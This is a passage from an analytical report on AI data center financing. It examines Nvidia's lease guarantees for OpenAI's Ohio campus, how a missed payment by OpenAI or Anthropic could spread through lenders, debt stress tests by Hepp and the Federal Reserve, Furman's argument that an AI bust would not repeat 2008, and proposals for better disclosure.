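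Nvidia's better argument is that it knows the equipment and can find another customer for it. Most AI developers already use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, so many companies could move in without rewriting their programs. That makes the campus easier to fill than one built around Google's TPUs. When its newest chips are scarce, Nvidia decides which customers get them first, so unlike an ordinary landlord, it could offer them to a company willing to take space in Ohio.

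Nvidia could look for several smaller tenants to replace OpenAI at the campus, though it would have to find them at about the same time. Its nine phases average about 470 megawatts each, only slightly more than Anthropic's planned site at Meridian Arc.

State of AI considers the argument about other customers strong but notes that Nvidia would have to find those customers after OpenAI had become insolvent or stopped paying. No one has ever had to find new tenants for an AI campus of several gigawatts. As with Anthropic's chips, Nvidia might find replacements quickly if OpenAI had lost out to a competitor, but not in a general slump, when the companies best able to fill the campus would be cutting back their own plans.

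Nvidia would then have to meet its other commitments too. By 25 October it had made guarantees totalling $118 billion, including the one for the Ohio campus, on top of the $32 billion of services it had agreed to buy from cloud companies. A fall in demand would leave those companies with unsold capacity just as Nvidia was looking for tenants in Ohio. Nvidia might have to buy capacity from CoreWeave and pay SB Energy's lenders in the same year, with less revenue from chip sales to cover both.

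Stratechery's *Nvidia's Risky Business*, written before the Ohio announcement, describes this kind of support as a disguised price cut. Nvidia keeps its chip prices high but helps customers borrow more cheaply and takes some of their risk. For example, if OpenAI had a 20 percent chance of defaulting and a default would cost Nvidia $37.7 billion, the expected cost of the guarantees would be about $7.5 billion, similar to a 4 percent discount on $175 billion of chips. Nvidia would record the full price as revenue at once, but would record the cost only if its estimate of the risk rose or OpenAI defaulted.

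Danni Hewson, an analyst at the investment company AJ Bell, told reporters in comments carried by Euronext that some circularity was inevitable because the industry has so few large companies, and that what matters is whether the investments earn decent returns. Her point is fair, because a supplier's guarantee does little harm if OpenAI's customers eventually pay enough to cover the rent and the chips. The objection to circularity is strongest when applied to Nvidia's sales, since orders that depend on its guarantees are weaker evidence of demand than orders from customers that could borrow without them.

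### What Nvidia would lose if OpenAI cut its orders

If all the supported buildings are open in fiscal 2032 and Nvidia expects OpenAI to buy a new generation of chips for them, the expected order would be $175 billion at the midpoint of Nvidia's range. Nvidia's computing and networking business had an operating margin of 71% in the quarter to July 2026. At that margin, the full order would earn Nvidia about $124 billion in operating profit.

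If OpenAI halves its chip order but keeps paying rent, Nvidia loses only chip sales, because its guarantees cover only missed rent. Nvidia may also have to pay on the guarantees if OpenAI cuts the order because it is insolvent. The table uses S&P's figure of $37.7 billion for the guarantee payment in an ordinary default and the $105 billion limit for the worst case.

| What happens | Chips Nvidia can't sell | Lost profit | Guarantee payment | Total loss |
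|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halves its order and pays rent; others buy the spare chips | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| OpenAI halves its order and pays rent; nobody buys the spare chips | $87.5 billion | $62 billion | $0 | $62 billion |
| OpenAI defaults; others buy half of the chips | $87.5 billion | $62 billion | $38 billion | $100 billion |
| OpenAI defaults; nobody buys the chips | $175 billion | $124 billion | $105 billion | $229 billion |

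In every case that costs Nvidia anything, it would lose more from missed sales than from its guarantees. It would lose those sales even without the guarantees, but the guarantees would also require it to pay cash when its revenue is already falling.

Nvidia could afford the $100 billion loss, which is less than five months of profit at its recent pace. Even the worst case is less than a year's profit. But if nobody wanted $175 billion of chips, Nvidia would also sell less to its other customers. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, and it couldn't come close to that if demand for AI computing had collapsed.

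The potential profit explains why Nvidia took the risk. If the guarantees were the only way to win the full order, Nvidia would gain $124 billion if OpenAI paid and lose $37.7 billion if OpenAI defaulted before buying the chips. It would break even at a default probability of about 77 percent. But if Nvidia could have sold the same chips elsewhere, it would have earned almost nothing for the risk of giving the guarantees.

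The table leaves out components that Nvidia orders before its customers commit. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to July 2026. The total includes $88 billion for fiscal 2029, when the first Ohio buildings should open. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these orders. If it couldn't use or cancel 25% of the fiscal 2029 supplies, it would have to pay $22 billion for parts it didn't need, even if OpenAI was still paying its rent.

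## How one missed payment could spread

Each of these deals has its own borrower, lenders and collateral, but most depend on payments from OpenAI or Anthropic. If either lab stopped paying, several deals would lose income at once, and the companies that lost it might then miss their own payments.

### The network in *Clouds of Credit*

Van Nieuwerburgh and Su examined this risk in *Clouds of Credit*, which the National Bureau of Economic Research issued on 16 November 2026. They mapped the financing obligations outstanding in mid-2026 among companies whose contracts link payments across the industry. According to Nordqvist (2026) in *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*, they also modeled a larger buildout and tested how it would hold up in bad times.

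A simplified example shows how losses travel through such a network. A company that doesn't receive a payment first uses its own spare money, and passes on only what it can't absorb:

Shortfall passed on = the larger of zero and (shortfall received − cushion)

Suppose a lab fails to pay a cloud company $6 billion. The cloud company rents its buildings from a developer, which has $1 billion left each year after paying its lenders. If the cloud company has a cushion of $6 billion, it still pays its full rent. With a cushion of $4 billion, it underpays by $2 billion, and the developer's lenders lose $1 billion. Halving the cushion to $2 billion triples the lenders' loss to $3 billion.

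Van Nieuwerburgh and Su found substantial equity cushions behind the obligations they mapped, so owners would have to lose a lot before creditors lost anything. This is reassuring about the debt that existed in mid-2026, but companies have since taken on much more. Nvidia signed its guarantees for the Ohio campus in August, and lenders announced the $63 billion loan for Anthropic's chips in October.

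The cushions are thinner in the modeled buildout, where debt pays for nearly 60 percent of the expansion, well above the 40 percent that Morgan Stanley projected for 2025–2028.

Average leverage of 60 percent can also hide weak projects. Suppose two campuses cost $100 million each, and one carries $30 million of debt and the other $90 million. If both lose a quarter of their value, lenders to the first are still safe, but lenders to the second are $15 million short. If each campus had borrowed $60 million, neither group would lose anything. Hyperion has leverage of 90 percent, like the second campus, although its lenders also have Meta's guarantee.

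To test the expanded network, the researchers modeled a state of low productivity, presumably one in which AI delivers less than investors hoped. When they ran the model again without payment spillovers among key firms, private losses were roughly 30 percent lower. The spillovers therefore made losses about 43 percent larger (for example, $100 billion instead of $70 billion).

The other 70 percent of the modeled losses would occur even if no key firm's missed payment hurt another, because weak productivity damages many companies directly. A guarantee that stopped OpenAI's trouble from reaching Oracle's lenders would not help a developer whose own tenant had also lost its customers. The 30 percent covers spillovers among a group of firms, so it isn't an estimate of what an OpenAI or Anthropic default would cause.

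The test shows how much spillovers could add to losses under the model's assumptions. As Nordqvist points out, it does not estimate how likely the bad state is.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic sit

Under the contracts in the financing cases, many payment chains start with the two labs. The labs' customers pay them, and that money then goes to cloud companies, chip owners and landlords, and finally to lenders.

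A lender might hold Oracle bonds, part of the loan for the Jupiter campus in New Mexico, and part of a CoreWeave chip loan. Its records would show three borrowers, but a missed payment by OpenAI could leave all three short of money. Anthropic pays for its chips and its data center space through separate arrangements. If it defaulted, the chip lenders would claim on Broadcom and the developers would claim on Google, just as both companies were losing a customer.

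The two labs' payment chains also overlap, because Microsoft and Amazon each have large contracts with both. If OpenAI failed because Anthropic had taken its customers, Anthropic's payments could partly replace OpenAI's. But if demand for AI fell, neither lab's payments could make up for the other's.

Suppose a lender has ten loans, each with a 5 percent chance of default in a year. If the defaults are independent, the chance that three or more borrowers default is about 1 percent, and the chance that all ten do is about one in ten trillion. If all ten borrowers depend entirely on the same lab, the chance that they all default together is 5 percent. The average is half a default a year in both cases, so a lender that looked only at averages would miss the difference.

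Losses can also spread without a missed payment. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh noted that hyperscalers own part of their data center space and lease the rest. If demand fell, they might move work into their own buildings and let their leases expire. A landlord could then lose a financially healthy tenant because a lab had cut its orders from that tenant.

He also found that the beta of listed data center landlords, which measures how much their shares tend to move when the stock market does, rose from roughly 0.5 to around 1. A 10 percent fall in the market used to go with a fall of about 5 percent in their shares, and now goes with about 10 percent. This is evidence of shared risk among shareholders, but weaker evidence of shared risk among lenders, who lose money only if the fall in share prices reflects trouble that also stops the rent.

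### The Chicago Booth stress test

Falling valuations can also spread trouble. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), the working paper behind Hepp's article for Chicago Booth, argues that long-term contracts act as "quasi-credit". The contracts raise a company's value, which lets it borrow more to pay for more infrastructure. If investors begin to doubt the contracts, the process reverses. The price of insuring Oracle's debt rose in December after a report of weak revenue at OpenAI, even though OpenAI hadn't missed a payment to Oracle.

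Chicago Booth's Hepp divided AI infrastructure debt into the groups below and asked who would lose money in a severe downturn.

| Type of debt | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' unsecured bonds | About $520 billion |
| Project and data center loans | About $250 billion |
| Private credit | About $200 billion |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | About $60 billion |
| Loans to specialist computing companies, secured by chips and other assets | About $35 billion |
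| Total | About $1,065 billion |

Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario cuts the value of AI-linked shares by $10 trillion to $14 trillion. He chose those figures to illustrate a severe shock, not to forecast one. Lenders lose $60 billion to $140 billion, at most about 1 percent of shareholders' losses, because a tenant can keep paying rent after its share price falls.

The type of loan determines how quickly the shock reaches lenders. A loan secured by shares usually has a loan-to-value test, which caps the debt at a percentage of the shares' value. Suppose a company borrows $60 million against shares worth $100 million, with a limit of 70 percent. If the shares fall to $80 million, the ratio rises to 75 percent, and the company has to repay some of the loan or pledge more shares. A data center loan has no such daily test. The shock reaches its lenders when the tenant's credit weakens, the borrower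 breaks a condition of the loan, or the debt comes due and nobody will refinance it.

Hepp's loss estimate equals 6 to 13 percent of the debt in the table. But he expects strong companies' bonds to fall in price rather than default. If all the losses were on the other $545 billion of debt, its lenders would lose 11 to 26 percent.

A default by Anthropic alone could cause a large share of the losses Hepp expects from an industry-wide downturn. Once the SPVs have drawn both of Anthropic's chip loans in full, about $24 billion of that debt will lack Broadcom's support. If Anthropic then defaulted and the lenders recovered none of that $24 billion, their loss would equal 17 percent of Hepp's upper estimate, or 40 percent of his lower one.

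Losses could exceed the $140 billion. Hepp estimated the private credit total because nobody publishes one, and he couldn't reliably measure vendor financing such as Nvidia's. His debt total also excludes about $675 billion of leases that hyperscalers have signed but not yet begun. He expects potential losses to grow as companies borrow more.

In his test, most of the first losses fall on private credit funds and specialized AI infrastructure funds, not on regulated banks. Those funds get their money mainly from pension plans and university endowments. Investors in business development companies (BDCs), which are funds that lend to businesses, would also lose money, and so would insurers owned by private equity firms. Banks lend to many of the same projects but usually get repaid earlier.

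Hepp thinks such losses could emerge slowly and be hard to see. Many of these lenders don't rely on short-term borrowing, and private loans seldom trade, so a fund can restructure a bad loan without anyone outside noticing. There might be a series of delayed projects, difficult refinancings and lower fund valuations rather than a sudden panic. That would give banks and regulators time to respond, but a pension plan might not discover its losses until long after a tenant got into trouble.

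Like *Clouds of Credit*, Hepp's test gives no probability for its scenario, so it can't be turned into an expected loss.

### Who holds the debt

The Federal Reserve included a section on data center borrowing in its November Financial Stability Report, which uses information available by 28 October. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that none of the five previous editions had one. The Fed found, much as Hepp did, that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, BDCs and other private debt funds hold the riskier portions of developers' debt.

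The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data center developers, AI-related SPVs, private credit funds and the utilities involved, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The total may include both a loan to Microsoft and a loan to a developer with an unrated tenant, so it doesn't show how much the banks could lose.

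Van Nieuwerburgh gave another estimate, which measures something different, in an interview with Brookings senior fellow Aaron Klein for the Brookings podcast episode *The $10 trillion question*. By his preliminary count, off-balance-sheet AI structures had issued about $1.4 trillion of debt, and banks held $700 billion to $800 billion of it.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, public debt | Over $1.1 trillion | Outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing |
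| Fed, new debt | Over $680 billion | Debt issued for advanced computing by October 2026 |
| Fed, company debt | About $800 billion | Debt on the balance sheets of seven large technology companies |
| Fed, other promises | Over $3 trillion | The same seven companies' future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees |
| Fed, banks | Close to $1 trillion | Large US banks' exposure to AI-related borrowers, including utilities |
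| Hepp | About $1.1 trillion | Five types of AI infrastructure debt |
| Van Nieuwerburgh's podcast | About $1.4 trillion, half held by banks | Debt from off-balance-sheet AI structures |

The $680 billion is new borrowing, so the $1.1 trillion outstanding includes some of it. The public total leaves out private loans. The $3 trillion is mostly money that companies might owe in future years, and the Fed didn't discount it for the delay. At an interest rate of 6 percent, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 56 cents today. Companies may also never have to pay anything on some of the guarantees.

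The $3 trillion excludes OpenAI's and Anthropic's own commitments because the Fed's seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Adding the labs' $665 billion and $900.9 billion would count some buildings and chips twice, since OpenAI's payments are supposed to cover Oracle's rent. But whether the seven companies can meet their commitments depends partly on whether the labs can meet theirs.

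The difference between Van Nieuwerburgh's podcast figure and Hepp's is harder to explain. Hepp's table contains only $545 billion of debt besides the hyperscalers' own bonds, while Van Nieuwerburgh attributed $1.4 trillion to off-balance-sheet structures alone. His figure may cover all AI debt, since the Fed's figure of $1.1 trillion for public debt plus Hepp's $200 billion for private credit comes close to it. If so, much of what banks hold could be ordinary debt of strong technology companies, which would make his estimate less alarming than it sounds.

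Banks can also be exposed through the funds that Hepp expects to lose money first. Van Nieuwerburgh put leverage at about 50 percent for private credit and 90 percent for banks, and noted that banks extend credit lines to private credit firms. Suppose a fund lends $100 million to a data center, half of it borrowed from a bank. The two loans add up to $150 million, but the project owes only $100 million. If the fund recovers $70 million, its investors lose $30 million and it can still repay the bank. The bank loses money only if the fund recovers less than $50 million.

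In this way, banks could hold half the debt while other investors take most of the first losses. The BIS calls the hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet arrangements "shadow borrowing" and says private credit funds and other institutional investors hold the debt. Some of those investors may owe money to banks.

### Would an AI bust become another 2008?

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, argued in late November that an AI bust would probably not cause a similar financial crisis. He expects investors to lose a lot of money if AI disappoints, but thinks the financial system probably won't amplify the losses as it did then (Furman (2026), in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*).

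Furman's main reason is that today's lenders know they are taking risks. In 2006, many people worried about house prices, but few worried about the AAA-rated securities that banks had built from mortgages. Financial firms used those securities as collateral for overnight loans. When the securities turned out to be unsafe, lenders stopped making the loans, and a housing slump became a banking crisis. Furman compares AI data centers to the houses, not to the securities.

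Leverage is also much lower. Some firms that held risky mortgage assets before the crisis were leveraged 30 to 40 times their equity, so a fall of about 3 percent in the assets' value could wipe them out. Furman says that BDCs, which make many private credit loans, have about one dollar of debt for each dollar of equity. Their assets could lose half their value before their own lenders lost anything. BDCs' debts also last nearly as long as the loans they make, so BDCs are less likely to have to sell those loans in a hurry.

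Households are in better shape too, with debt at 66 percent of GDP, down from about 98 percent at the 2008 peak. According to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值*, the Fed described the banking system as sound and resilient, and banks' capital was close to record levels. Together with Hepp's results, this is good evidence that an AI bust would most likely cause large losses for investors but not widespread bank failures.

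Furman's point about nervous lenders holds best for the weakest borrowers. CoreWeave issued unsecured bonds at 9.6 percent, and they have since traded at yields of 15 percent or more. Of the 23 market contacts interviewed for the Fed's survey in September and October, 87 percent named AI as a major risk to financial stability, up from 50 percent in the spring.

But high interest rates protect lenders partly at borrowers' expense. A company that had to replace $1 billion of debt at 9.6 percent with debt at 15 percent would pay $54 million more a year in interest. If it couldn't afford that, the higher rate could cause the default lenders feared.

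Lenders seem much less nervous about debt with a strong guarantor, as the small premium on River Bend's bonds showed. Furman notes that even Hyperion's bonds paid 2¼ percentage points more than Treasuries, so investors did charge for some risk. Still, the price of Hyperion's bonds rose sharply after the sale. By Furman's own reasoning, guaranteed debt needs the closest watching because investors would be least prepared for losses on it.

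Furman says the risks are growing and is tracking them on his website, the Econvitals Risk Monitor. The five biggest AI spenders used about half of the cash from their businesses for capital spending in 2024 and 95 percent in the most recent four quarters. Borrowing paid for about 9 percent of their capital spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026.

Van Nieuwerburgh's argument implies that the danger would also increase if funds began to finance data center loans with overnight borrowing, if banks accepted AI debt as safe collateral, or if lenders became careless because they planned to sell their loans. His March draft cites early evidence from Gete and Mercader that lenders are making data center mortgages to sell to other investors.

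BDCs are already under some pressure. 樊 reports that their prices have fallen, that investors have withdrawn more money than they put in, and that funds continue to limit withdrawals. The limits reduce the risk of a fire sale because a fund doesn't have to sell its loans at once. But investors who need their money and can't withdraw it may sell something else instead.

*After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University policy paper, is more pessimistic than Furman. It argues that the economy relies too heavily on AI investment and that opaque financing could turn a market correction into an economy-wide crash like 2008. That reliance could make a recession worse. But a recession can be severe without a banking crisis, and opacity alone doesn't produce the overnight borrowing that made 2008 so destructive.

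On the podcast, Klein compared data center SPVs with the structured investment vehicles of the 2000s, which bought long-term mortgage debt with short-term borrowing. Van Nieuwerburgh saw a resemblance but said most AI projects fund long-term assets with long-term debt. He said investors still can't tell whether a bust would resemble 2008 or 2001, when technology shares collapsed but banks survived.

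In March, he wrote that it "would be premature to conclude that the sector poses systemic risk" like that of past credit booms. This is more cautious than the headline of Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma*, which says data centers "pose a significant risk to the financial system." A BIS bulletin in January said the risks to financial stability appeared moderate, though companies have borrowed heavily since then.

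By September, Van Nieuwerburgh was warning that the new financing could make exposures "more layered, correlated, and difficult to observe" (Van Nieuwerburgh). Furman's evidence of low average leverage at BDCs is reassuring, but it doesn't remove that concern because it doesn't show how many of their loans depend on OpenAI. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to judge.

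The Brookings discussants may have addressed this disagreement, but in early October the page for Van Nieuwerburgh's paper had only his conference draft, not their comments.

### What better disclosure would reveal

Van Nieuwerburgh wants investors and regulators to be able to see who bears the risk in each project, which would require different bodies to act. He told Klein that the aim was to price risk properly and spot concentrations early, not to stop investment.

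The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, could change when companies record uncertain obligations and when they must include an SPV's debt in their own accounts. Stricter rules might put some of the debt for Anthropic's chips on the balance sheet of Anthropic or a company that supports it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission could require public companies to explain such obligations more fully than they now do in footnotes. Until OpenAI goes public, investors would learn more about it from Oracle, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Nvidia than from OpenAI.

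Van Nieuwerburgh also wants the Fed, the Treasury and other regulators to record, for each major project, who owns the assets, who holds the debt, who signs the lease, who guarantees construction or resale value, and who would lose money if demand fell short. His March draft adds the terms on which tenants can leave.

| Information | What it would reveal about the labs |
|---|---|
| Who signs the lease, and whose payments fund the rent | How much of Oracle's $288 billion of future leases depends on OpenAI |
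| When a customer or tenant can leave, and what it would owe | How much of OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle is firm |
| Who guarantees a project, and when the guarantee starts and ends | How long Anthropic's lenders can rely on Google or Broadcom |
| Who owns each project and holds its debt | Which banks, insurers and pension plans would lose money if a lab defaulted |

A regulator would have to follow the payments back to the final customer, as Nordqvist recommends that lenders do with their own loans. If it recorded only who signed each lease, it would often find Oracle or Fluidstack instead of OpenAI or Anthropic.

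Companies have a fair reason to keep some contract terms private, since prices and exit terms would help their competitors. Regulators could collect the contracts confidentially and publish totals for each lab. Even totals would help in a downturn. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in November that opacity "can exacerbate selloffs" because investors don't know where the risk is. If investors couldn't tell which funds had lent against OpenAI's contracts, they might pull money out of all the funds.

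The Fed already tests how large banks would cope with a severe recession. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, said in November that staff had begun modeling AI scenarios, including one in which AI disappoints. To estimate how much an OpenAI default would cost the banks, the staff would need to know which private credit funds hold the loans behind OpenAI's data centers and how much those funds have borrowed from banks.
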